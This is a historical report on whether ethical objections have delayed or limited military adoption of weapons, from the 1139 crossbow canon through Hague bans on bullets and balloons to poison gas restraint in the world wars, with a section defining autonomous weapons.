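# Have ethical objections ever slowed military adoption of new weapons?

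## What would count as slowing a weapon?

People have condemned new weapons as inhumane since at least the twelfth century, when the Catholic Church denounced the crossbow, and since 1868 governments have written some of those complaints into treaties. An ethical objection to a weapon is a claim that having or using it is wrong, whether on moral grounds or under the laws of war. People have long disagreed about whether such objections have ever held armies back. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer, gave the classic statement of the sceptical view at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where he said that the charge that a device is barbarous "has always been made against new weapons, which have nevertheless eventually ..." Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, opens a survey of weapons from poison to nuclear arms with this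 quotation.

*The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900) records that the United States cast the only vote against a proposed ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Mahan defended the vote with three reasons, which he put in the minutes. First, nobody had yet built a practical shell of this kind, so nobody could know whether it would decide battles or injure men more than necessary. Second, critics had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and everyone now used them without scruple. Third, he thought it illogical to be tender about gas when the delegates all accepted that a warship could sink another at midnight and leave four or five hundred men to drown.

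Mahan's claim could be true of every weapon in history even if objections mattered a great deal, because "eventually" covers armies that adopted a weapon thirty years late or with half its uses forbidden. His examples are also a biased sample. Firearms and torpedoes came to mind because armies and navies had them, whereas no one at The Hague would have cited a device that some ministry had quietly dropped.

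### Stages and outcomes

Adoption runs from development through production and fielding to use in war. A state shows restraint when it holds back at any of these stages from a weapon it could have. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts agreements between states in much the same way. Some, like the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, try to keep the underlying technology out of reach. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions leave the technology available but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. Other treaties limit how many weapons a state may own in peacetime, and some apply only to use in war. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as a success only if it changes what states do, which is a sensible test because a state can sign a treaty without changing its behavior. They also count tacit restraint, where two sides hold back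 without signing anything.

An objection to a weapon can have four outcomes:

- Prevented: no state adopts the weapon. The usual example is the laser built to blind soldiers permanently, which states outlawed in 1995 before any army had made it ordinary equipment. That was a pre-emptive ban, a prohibition that comes before a weapon enters general service.
- Delayed: states adopt the weapon, or a way of using it, later than they otherwise would have. Early in the twentieth century states at first held back their submarines in wartime and then, under the pressure of fighting, stopped doing so.
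- Narrowed: states adopt the weapon but accept limits on its type or use, as when many armies kept their landmines under rules about marking and monitoring minefields.
- Unaffected: states adopt the weapon as if nobody had objected. Mahan's torpedo is a fair illustration.

These examples show what happened to each weapon, but not whether the objection was the reason. Delay is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires knowing when the weapon would have arrived without the objection. Weapons programmes constantly fall behind schedule because money runs short or the engineering fails, so an objector can easily take credit for a delay that would have happened regardless.

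### The problem of cause

A state may decline to build or use a weapon because its leaders think it wrong. It may also do so because the weapon is too expensive, because it has little military value (it achieves nothing in war that the available alternatives do not), or because of reciprocity (the enemy would otherwise answer in kind). From outside, these cases look alike, because in each one the weapon stays in storage or is never built.

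Scharre and Lamberth write that fear of enemy reprisal, not international opprobrium, restrains armies in the heat of war. If they are right, much of what looks like conscience is self-protection. The two motives are hard to distinguish in the treaty that Mahan voted against, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899). Its opening lines appeal to humanitarian sentiment, but it bound its parties only in wars among themselves and lapsed as soon as an outsider joined the fighting. A government would have acted the same way whether it obeyed the treaty on principle or to spare its own troops a gas attack.

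Objections to a weapon can also mix ethics with cost. The Russian government, which had called the 1899 conference, proposed to forbid new firearms of every description, more powerful explosives, bombardment from balloons and the use of submarines in naval battles. In the note that first proposed the conference (reprinted in Scott, 1915, *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*), Russia had complained at length that armaments were eating up labour and capital and had become a crushing burden on the peoples who paid for them. That concern is not apparent from the list of proposals alone, which looks humanitarian.

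An objection can also work through people it does not convince. A general may see nothing wrong with a weapon and still avoid it because allies or voters would punish him for using it. Such a weapon carries a stigma, a shared sense that using it disgraces the user. Scholars speak of a taboo when use becomes almost unthinkable. The general's restraint still counts as an effect of the objection, since without the objection he would have had nothing to fear. The test is whether the weapon would have been adopted sooner, or with fewer limits, if nobody had objected.

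Four kinds of evidence help to answer that, and archives are the most direct because minutes and memoranda preserve the reasons that officials gave. The minutes from 1899, for example, show Mahan arguing that too little was known about gas shells to ban them, and that a ban would be inconsistent with the treatment of other weapons. The American vote alone might suggest that the US Navy wanted the shells. Archives can still mislead, because officials prefer to give respectable reasons rather than embarrassing ones, especially in public sessions. And if everyone in a ministry finds a weapon unthinkable, nobody proposes it, so the archives hold no record of the moral restraint where it was strongest.

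Another approach is to compare states that face the same incentives, but the 1899 conference shows how this can mislead. A large majority there wanted to ban bullets that expand in the body. Britain refused, saying that its fully jacketed rifle bullet had failed to stop attackers in colonial fighting. The Netherlands also fought colonial wars, yet it pressed for the ban. Holls summarises an informal meeting at which the Dutch delegate, Jonkheer van Karnebeek, tried to win the British over. He told them that Dutch troops valued a bullet that could penetrate jungle and stockades, and were quite happy with the fully jacketed kind. The ban would have deprived the Netherlands of very little, so its support is weak evidence that the Dutch had stronger moral objections than the British. Such a comparison is evidence about morality only when the weapon is worth about as much to both states.

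Survey experiments avoid that difficulty by holding the military facts fixed. Researchers describe an imaginary strike to randomly chosen groups of people, change one detail, such as the type of weapon or its chance of success, and see how many in each group approve. The method can show whether people object to a weapon as such or merely doubt that it works. It is limited because the respondents are mostly civilians judging an invented war in which nobody they know is at risk.

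The strongest evidence comes from cases where a state's incentives change. If a useless weapon becomes useful, or an enemy can no longer retaliate, and the state still holds back, then uselessness or fear of retaliation cannot have been the whole reason for its restraint. In 2025 several European states announced or pursued plans to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) attributes this to strategic anxiety and treats it as a warning about how fragile such rules are once defence planners see a weapon as useful. This is some evidence that the states' earlier restraint depended on feeling safe. The objection may still have had an effect before then, because restraint that eventually ends is still a delay.

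### The legal ideas

Since 1868 objectors have often argued in legal terms, citing the same few rules. The oldest in treaty form is the rule against unnecessary suffering, which forbids weapons that injure soldiers more than disabling them requires. It dates from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles and condemned arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men." Watts shows that almost every state accepts the principle but hardly any two agree on what it requires. An 1874 text used the phrase "calculated to cause" such suffering, which suggests that the designer must have intended it. The English version of the 1899 rules changed this to "of a nature to cause", which suggests that the effect alone is enough. At a conference of experts in 1974, some participants disliked the term "unnecessary suffering" because they thought all suffering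 in war was unnecessary.

This vagueness let the British delegates of 1899 judge their own case. They said they fully accepted the St Petersburg principle, and argued that their new bullet had the minimum stopping power a soldier needs, so whatever suffering it caused was necessary. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, pointed out the opposite danger in precise rules. If a treaty bans one detail of construction, an engineer can avoid that detail and design something worse, such as a bullet that tumbles end over end inside the body.

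Distinction is the rule that attacks must be aimed at military targets and not at civilians. It mostly governs how soldiers use a weapon, since a soldier can point the same rifle at an enemy or a bystander. A weapon breaks the rule by its nature only if nobody can direct it at a military target. Objections based on distinction are therefore more likely to restrict a weapon's use than to prevent its adoption.

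The Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate at the 1899 conference, applies to cases that no treaty covers. It keeps soldiers and civilians under the protection of the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience until states agree on fuller rules. Campaigners value the clause because it seems to give public revulsion some legal weight. Lawyers still disagree about whether it can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules.

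States apply most of these principles to their own weapons in private. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires each party to review any new weapon it studies, develops or acquires and determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances." The United States is not a party but conducts reviews under its own military regulations. No outside body checks the conclusions, and few governments publish them. A review may therefore stop or alter a weapon without leaving a public record, which is one more reason to distrust a history based only on famous weapons.

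Since 1980, states have done much of their bargaining over particular weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which members add rules in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind. The convention has 128 states parties, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In November 2026, for example, a review conference could not open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

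Because the CCW works by consensus, it can fail to ban a weapon even when most of its members want the ban. It can adopt a ban only if even the most reluctant military power among them finds it tolerable, so the ban may require that power to give up little.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the Pentagon's, but states have not agreed on an international one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in full in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that an operator can monitor and override, provided they can select and attack targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks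 only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to an aircraft the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* classifies a weapon as autonomous by its function rather than its physical form, so the same machine can be autonomous in one use and not in another. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This report therefore uses "autonomous targeting" for the act itself, in which software selects and attacks a particular target without a person approving that strike. If an army bought weapons capable of autonomous targeting but forbade it,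 that would be a clear case of narrowing a weapon's use.

Remotely piloted drones and target-recommending software are often confused with autonomous targeting. A drone's pilot, who may be thousands of miles away, watches through a camera and decides when to fire. The distance raises its own moral questions, but a person still chooses the target. Target-recommending software sorts through intelligence and proposes people or places to attack, and a person then approves or rejects each proposal. As long as that approval is required, the strike is not autonomous targeting, even if the approval is hasty or badly informed and the software did nearly all the work before it.

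It is sometimes unclear whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether drones that hunt them down one by one are still attacking a target that a person selected. Outsiders also often cannot establish what a weapon did. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones being used against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes that. It is therefore also uncertain when militaries first adopted autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's definition, Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, was arguably one in the early 1990s, about twenty years before governments began to discuss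 autonomous weapons at the CCW.

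## Did objections before 1914 keep any weapon off the battlefield?

### The crossbow

The Catholic Church's condemnation of the crossbow is the oldest weapons ban that people still cite regularly, usually as proof that such bans fail. Pope Innocent II and nearly a thousand prelates adopted it at the Second Lateran Council in April 1139, as one of thirty canons, or Church rules. In the translation that Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council* reproduces, Canon 29, a single sentence, forbids anyone, on pain of anathema (expulsion from the Church), to practise the "deadly and God-detested art" of slingers and archers against Christians and Catholics.

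That version does not mention crossbows. The Latin text condemns *sagittarii*, who were archers, and *ballistarii*, who could be crossbowmen or operators of larger throwing machines. Many modern translators prefer "crossbowmen" for *ballistarii*. On any translation, the bishops also condemned the ordinary bow, which popular accounts tend to leave out.

Scholars also disagree about whether the canon concerned war at all. H. J. Schroeder, who translated it, thought the bishops meant a kind of tournament in which men shot for wagers, a practice Pope Urban II had condemned in 1097. Watts mentions this reading but declines to judge it. It fits the text poorly, because the council banned tournaments in a separate canon, and a rule about betting would hardly need to specify that the targets were Christians. *War and Chivalry*, in a passage quoted on History Stack Exchange, treats the canon as an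 extension of the Peace and Truce of God, the Church's long effort to limit fighting among Christians. The same council put priests, merchants and farmers under permanent protection and forbade fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning. On this account, the bishops wanted to reduce Christian deaths and targeted the weapons that were causing many of them.

Scharre and Lamberth prefer a political explanation, that the ruling class hated the crossbow because it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. They reject the theory that contemporaries found killing from a distance inhuman, arguing that ordinary bows had a longer range and nobody had objected to them. But the canon includes an objection to archers, which weakens this argument. It also weakens the political explanation, because a bow took years to master and so gave an untrained man no such advantage.

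Commanders ignored the bishops, whatever the bishops had meant. Richard I of England and Philip Augustus of France both employed many crossbowmen, and a crossbow wound killed Richard in 1199. Watts describes the crossbow as the dominant hand-held missile weapon in most of western Europe from the late twelfth century to the fourteenth, and some cities made owning one a condition of citizenship. Crossbows were widely used because they pierced armour, cost relatively little and were easy to use, according to the Fitzwilliam Museum's *The Crossbow in Battle*.

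Conrad III of Germany is the only ruler reputed to have obeyed the canon. A 1961 magazine article, also quoted on History Stack Exchange, credits him with keeping crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years and urging other rulers to do the same. That is exactly the time from the council to the end of his reign in 1152, so the figure may come from subtracting dates rather than from any record of his campaigns. Even if the story is true, he persuaded nobody. The canon had no effect on the use of the crossbow. English parliaments did restrict ownership of crossbows in the sixteenth century, but they did so to keep men practising with the longbow.

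### Firearms in Japan

Governments tried to control guns for similarly practical reasons. In 1523 Henry VIII of England banned anyone with an income below £100 a year from owning one. Scharre and Lamberth note that he reversed the policy in 1543, when he went to war with France and needed men who could shoot.

Japan is supposed to be the country where such a restriction held, a claim that comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Guns reached Japan in the mid-sixteenth century, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making and improving them. By 1575, according to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had prevailed over swords. Perrin argued that after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than two hundred years, until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The moral part of his argument is that the samurai,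 the hereditary warrior class, revered the sword, and that a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman at a distance seemed to diminish its users.

Scharre and Lamberth largely follow Perrin and rank the case among the most successful weapons restrictions in history. By their account, the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had just unified the country, ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city in 1607 and required official permission for every gun. Two years later it put the smiths on salaries so they didn't need other customers. Output fell to a few dozen large guns one year and 250 to 300 small ones the next, in a country with about half a million samurai.

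Japanese historians have rejected the thesis that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence, most of it from local weapons registers. Villagers in parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, a period that includes the year in which Perrin says the abandonment began. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. On one mountain, 955 households had 436 guns between them in 1745. After a large uprising in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

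Villagers mostly used these guns to hunt, and to kill or drive off the boar and deer that ate their crops. They seldom turned them on people. The shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water, and lords and villagers came to an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Enomoto says the lords held back because they feared losing their legitimacy in the eyes of the people they governed, not because they thought guns dishonourable. Meanwhile, the samurai had made marksmanship one of their martial arts, and great lords paraded guns in their processions, which suggests that guns carried little stigma.

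Registered hunting guns are weak evidence about the state of an army, however, and part of Perrin's account still holds. Gun-making did shrink, and military technology stood still. When the American ships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannon were more than two hundred years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while the Americans had 64-pounders. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) defends Perrin by quoting Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and that peace alone would not have done so. Manufacture did not end entirely, since *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, records that smiths went on supplying the shogunate. But Astroth is probably right that the decline was a deliberate policy.

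The policy was meant to protect the government's power. The government had just won a civil war and did not want its former enemies to rearm, and it could safely let its own arsenal decay because no foreign army threatened it. *A Giant Step Back*, a 1979 review of the book in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubts that a closed feudal country in a long peace could show that technology is controllable. The restraint ended once a foreign threat appeared. The shogunate fell in 1867, and by the end of the century Japan was a military power equal to the Europeans. Political control had limited who could make and carry guns, but there is no good evidence that ethical objections affected their adoption.

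### Exploding and expanding bullets

States had more success in limiting ammunition. In 1675, while at war with each other, France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed at Strasbourg not to use poisoned bullets for the rest of the war. The first modern ban followed almost two centuries later. In 1863 Russian engineers developed a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to explode in soft targets, including the human body. Tsar Alexander II then invited other governments to St Petersburg to renounce the bullet.

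The governments argued that exploding bullets caused unnecessary suffering, because an ordinary bullet already puts a man out of action and an explosion inside him adds pain but no military advantage. Their 1868 declaration banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, roughly the weight of a 30 mm shell, so it did not affect ordinary artillery. It applied only in wars among the states that joined, which eventually numbered nineteen.

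Russia proposed to ban its own invention, and its motives are disputed. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven wrote in 1973 that he could find no self-interest behind the proposal. Watts reports that twelve years later Kalshoven had changed his mind and thought Russia was worried about its own troops. Others suspect that Russia feared an arms race it could not afford. Russia could have had either motive and still objected sincerely. If its rivals had copied the bullet, Russian soldiers would have suffered the same wounds as everyone else's, and Russia would have had to pay to keep up.

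Armies gave up very little under the ban until aircraft gave small explosive rounds another important use. Draft rules for air warfare in 1923 allowed explosive bullets "by or against aircraft", and many armies later fielded exploding 12.7 mm rounds for use against light vehicles. These weigh far less than 400 grams, as do many tracer rounds and small grenades. Watts therefore says the ban is widely regarded as obsolete. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from the same history that states have kept to the spirit of the ban, because armies have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person.

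Armies adopted small explosive projectiles for use against equipment, so that class of weapon was restricted but not prevented. The bullet of 1867, designed to burst in a human body, was almost entirely kept out of use. Armies have the skill to make such a bullet, so engineering does not explain its absence. The ethical objection probably helped, but the bullet also offered little advantage over an ordinary one.

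Expanding bullets were a harder case, because Britain, a great power, was using them in 1899 and wanted to keep them. The dum-dum, named after a British arsenal near Calcutta, had a soft lead core inside a hard jacket. The makers left the tip bare, or in other designs cut the jacket, so that the lead spread on impact and tore a much larger wound. Most delegates at The Hague thought this inflicted needless suffering. Britain argued that it needed the bullets for colonial fighting. With American support, it also argued that a ban would be futile, since armies would switch to larger-calibre bullets to recover the lost stopping power.

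The conference adopted the ban over their objections, and Britain joined it in 1907. Like the 1899 gas declaration, the ban covered only wars among its parties. The peoples Britain fought in its colonies were not parties, so the treaty left Britain free to use the bullet in the wars for which it had demanded it. Watts thinks this probably explains why Britain changed its position.

In wars between states, armies have mostly kept to the ban on expanding bullets. The United States never joined it but has indicated that it would apply it in international conflicts, and the statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of expanding bullets as a war crime. Lawyers recognise some likely exceptions, such as hostage rescues, where an expanding bullet is less likely to pass through its target and kill the hostage. The ban thus narrowed the use of these bullets, and there is a stronger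 case for crediting the ethical objection here than with the crossbow or the Japanese gun. Britain had the factories, the bullets and a military argument for using them, and it still accepted a limit. But the limit applied to enemies who could fire the same bullets back, and against whom the jacketed bullet worked well enough.

### Bombs from balloons

The 1899 conference also imposed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Scharre and Lamberth explain that the worry was that balloons could pass over the front line and bombard undefended cities indiscriminately. Nobody argued that a bomb from the air hurt more than a shell from a gun. The delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but Crozier, the American delegate, persuaded them to make it temporary. He argued that the balloons of 1899 could not be steered and would drop their bombs on whoever was underneath,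 but that a later machine might be accurate enough to decide a battle and so save lives. He did not want to forbid such a machine in advance.

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons rested on the argument that such bombs could not be aimed well enough to spare civilians. The ban was temporary, and states gave up almost nothing by accepting it. Austria had tried floating bombs over Venice on unmanned balloons in 1849, with little result. Britain was the only great power that did not sign the ban. It took balloons to the South African war that began in October 1899, but used them for observation rather than bombing. Since no treaty prevented Britain from bombing, it probably refrained because balloons made poor bombers.

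By the time states met again in 1907, the ban had lapsed and steerable airships were flying. The second conference renewed the ban until the close of a third, which never met. Support had moved towards the states with less to lose from the ban. France and Germany, which led the world in airships, declined to sign, as did Italy, Japan and Russia. Britain, which lagged behind France and Germany, now signed.

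Italy went to war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya in September 1911 and shipped a few aeroplanes to Tripoli. On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti flew over an Ottoman camp at Ain Zara and threw small grenades at it, in what historians usually count as the first bombing from an aeroplane. Italy had refused to sign the 1907 renewal of the original 1899 ban.

For most of those twelve years, no one had a suitable machine. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and for several years afterwards aeroplanes could barely carry a pilot and a passenger. The Italians flew their first reconnaissance mission in Libya on 23 October 1911 and dropped their first bombs nine days later. The ban therefore had no effect on bombing from the air, which had to wait until engineers built suitable aircraft.

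## Why has poison gas been used so rarely since 1918?

### From Ypres to mustard gas

The 1899 conference also banned its parties from firing projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", and that ban was still in force when war broke out in August 1914. Within weeks French troops were throwing tear-gas grenades, which French police had used before the war. The British army considered a similar irritant that winter. According to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, the British thought the chemical too mild to break the Hague rules but turned it down because Germany might copy it.

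Germany experimented on a larger scale. In October 1914 it fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle, apparently without the enemy noticing the chemical. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 at Russian positions at Bolimów, but the weather was too cold for the chemical to evaporate properly. By then the western front had settled into trenches, which protected men from shell fragments but not from poisoned air. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led the work, suggested releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers released about 170 tons near the Belgian town of Ypres. The cloud killed or injured some 6,000 French troops. The survivors fled, leaving a gap in the line, but the German command had refused to provide reserves to exploit it.

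Britain and France protested that the attack broke international law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, and that it had used cylinders. Germany probably came up with this argument afterwards, so Ypres is a weaker example than it seems of the evasion that Captain Crozier had predicted in the debate on bullets. According to SIPRI, Haber proposed cylinders because shells were scarce and the high command doubted that they could cover enough ground. Scharre and Lamberth add that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, which suggests that it had little regard for the declaration's wording.

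Watts mentions a more favourable view of the declaration, that it explains some of the months in which both sides held back from using gas. On that view, it did delay the use of gas, but by less than nine months. Part of that delay also came about because the generals had expected to fight a war of movement, to which gas was not suited.

The Allies decided in early May to retaliate with gas. At Loos in September, British chlorine helped the infantry take the foremost German positions along 12 kilometres of front, but it also blew back and injured about 2,500 British soldiers, ten of whom died. Both sides soon moved to gas shells, in open breach of the declaration. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lingers on the ground, and a year later gas made up half the ammunition in a typical German divisional dump. Watts gives totals of up to 66 million gas shells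 and more than a million soldiers affected. According to Scharre and Lamberth, gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

### A promise not to strike first

Gas had some defenders after the war because its death toll had been low. General Amos Fries, who headed the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought it as sportsmanlike as the machine gun. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to restrict gas only as they might restrict high explosive, by not using it against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use anyway. That treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 reused its wording. The Protocol, which is still in force, prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war.

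The political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that the ban owed much to luck. Delegates accepted it in 1899 largely because they did not think it mattered much, and again in 1922 because it seemed to repeat what states had already agreed. Meanwhile, chemical companies that wanted tariffs and gas-warfare departments that wanted budgets published wild predictions about gas attacks to win support for preparations, but instead frightened the public into supporting a ban. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the later treaties would have been possible without the 1899 declaration. If they are right, the declaration had more effect after 1918 than during the war.

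The Protocol did not forbid anyone to make or store gas, and many states narrowed it further when they ratified. France, for example, declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to apply to any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. These reservations made the treaty a promise not to use gas first, and a government that relied on the threat of retaliation had good reason to keep a stockpile. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975. Senator David Reed had complained that the ban would oblige American soldiers to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, instead of blinding it for an hour and disarming it.

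Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, in breach of the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used it in China after 1937. Japan had not ratified the Protocol, so it broke the general rule that the treaty proclaimed rather than a treaty obligation of its own. Neither Ethiopia nor China had gas to retaliate with. The Italian government also argued that Ethiopia was unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation", as if the rule protected only certain peoples.

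### The decisions of the Second World War

Some observers concluded from the use of gas in Ethiopia that the next European war would be a gas war, and both sides prepared for one. American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) puts wartime production at about 135,000 tons of chemical agents in the United States, 70,000 in Germany and 40,000 in Britain. Yet outside China, armies used gas only in a few isolated incidents. The archives show that senior people on both sides proposed using gas several times, and give some idea of what stopped them.

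President Roosevelt hated gas and said so publicly. In *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942), he warned that the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure" if Japan kept gassing the Chinese. In June 1943 he extended the warning to all the Axis powers and pledged that America would never use such weapons unless its enemies did so first. His secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had opposed an earlier proposal for a public promise, arguing that only fear of American retaliation deterred anyone. The 1943 statement contained the threat that Stimson relied on, but it also constrained Roosevelt's own generals. SIPRI reports that planners assumed he would reject any proposal to start a gas war.

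Churchill had no such scruples. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes his instruction that September that Britain "should never begin, but we must be able to reply". Even so, Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. By July 1944 German V-1 flying bombs were falling on England, and Churchill asked his military advisers for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether it would help Britain to drench German cities with gas. He thought it absurd to consider morality. Everybody had used gas in the First World War, he wrote, while the bombing of open cities, forbidden then, was now routine, so it was just a matter of changing fashion. But he wanted gas used only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year.

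The chiefs of staff replied on 26 July that gas would do neither. They argued that gas attacks would divert bombers from more effective raids without being decisive, and that Germany could retaliate against English cities and perhaps against Allied prisoners. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, grumbling that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

In *Churchill and Gas*, Julian Lewis (2013), a British MP who has written a study of wartime military planning, says that the parsons had nothing to do with stopping Churchill from using gas. He points out that the chiefs argued entirely on military grounds in their report, and he quotes Churchill's belief that the Germans had held back only because "they fear the retaliation". This is strong evidence that military reasons were enough to stop Churchill, but weaker evidence that nobody had moral reasons.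 Churchill had asked for a study by sensible people and not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so an officer who objected on principle would have been wise to write about bomber capacity instead.

German commanders had little use for gas while they were winning. General Ochsner, whose account SIPRI quotes, explained that the invasions of 1939–42 depended on speed, and that gas would have contaminated the ground ahead of the tanks and overloaded the supply lines. Once the Allies controlled the air, he wrote, using gas even against partisans would have given the Allies an excuse to use it on German armies and perhaps on Germany itself. By then Germany had developed the nerve gases tabun and sarin, which were much deadlier than any gas the Allies had, but it wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too.

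A few Nazi leaders, including Joseph Goebbels, pressed to use nerve gas in the autumn of 1944. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Hitler once suggested at a conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, but dropped the idea when nobody supported him. Speer also said he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories. He told part of this story while on trial for his life, so he had a motive to exaggerate. Hitler had himself been gassed in 1918 and is supposed to have loathed the weapon, but historians disagree about whether he authorised its use in 1945.

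Meanwhile, the German state was murdering prisoners with Zyklon B and carbon monoxide in the gas chambers of its camps. This was genocide, not a method of fighting, so it needs a different explanation from the restraint on the battlefield. But it shows that the Nazi leadership did not think gas too cruel to use on human beings. According to Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in September 1944 to threaten Germany with gas attacks unless it stopped gassing Jews. The Joint Chiefs concluded that such pleas fell outside their responsibilities.

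The Pacific war provides the best test, because the fear of retaliation there eventually disappeared. After the battle of Tarawa in November 1943, where American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service asked permission to use gas on the Japanese. He argued that Japan could not retaliate because the Americans controlled the air. The army refused because Germany might treat gas in the Pacific as an excuse to use it against the coming landings in France. In early 1945 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wanted to use gas in the attack on Okinawa. He later said the British had stopped him because they still feared German gas attacks on England.

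Germany surrendered on 8 May. Three weeks later Marshall proposed gas again, this time to "drench" and sicken Japanese troops in their last strongholds. He said it was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, wanted to use it on Japan itself. Army planners noted that Japan had made only about 7,500 tons of gas and had limited ability to retaliate, mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. openDemocracy describes a plan to drop more than 56,000 tons of gas bombs on Japanese cities in the first fifteen days.

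Among the president's senior military advisers, only Admiral William Leahy opposed using gas on principle. He had told Roosevelt in 1944 that gas and germ warfare would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of", and he now reminded Marshall of Roosevelt's pledge. The National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* says that President Truman refused to approve gas, citing Roosevelt's policy, but American Heritage concludes that Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman. On either account, the pledge mattered because it meant that only a president could authorise gas, and he would have had to break his predecessor's word in public. But Japan surrendered in August, before the planned invasion, so the pledge had to restrain the United States for only about three months after the threat of German retaliation had ended.

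### Fear, usefulness and stigma

Fear of retaliation explains most of the restraint in Europe. It also explains why gas was used against Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate in kind. Governments watched each other closely for signs of gas use. In October 1943, a British air raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, most by asphyxiation, and the strange colours of the bodies persuaded the Germans that the British had dropped gas. They had begun preparing a gas attack of their own when post-mortems showed that the victims had died from the effects of the fire started by the raid.

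Fear of retaliation does not explain why the Americans did not use gas in the summer of 1945. It also does not explain why the prospect of retaliation stopped gas in Europe but not the bombing of cities, since Britain and Germany both knew that the other could bomb back. Price and Tannenwald answer that statesmen had treated gas for decades as a special threshold, so crossing it seemed to invite a special kind of disaster. The British chiefs' reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. They expected gas to add little to a bombing campaign already under way, so even a moderate risk of retaliation outweighed the benefit.

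Poison gas has been used rarely partly because of its military drawbacks. It depended on the weather, and SIPRI notes that a small change in conditions could multiply the ammunition needed by ten or twenty. The side using gas also needed masks, protective clothing and extra medical supplies. The American naval chief, Admiral Ernest King, thought high explosive was more effective, pound for pound.

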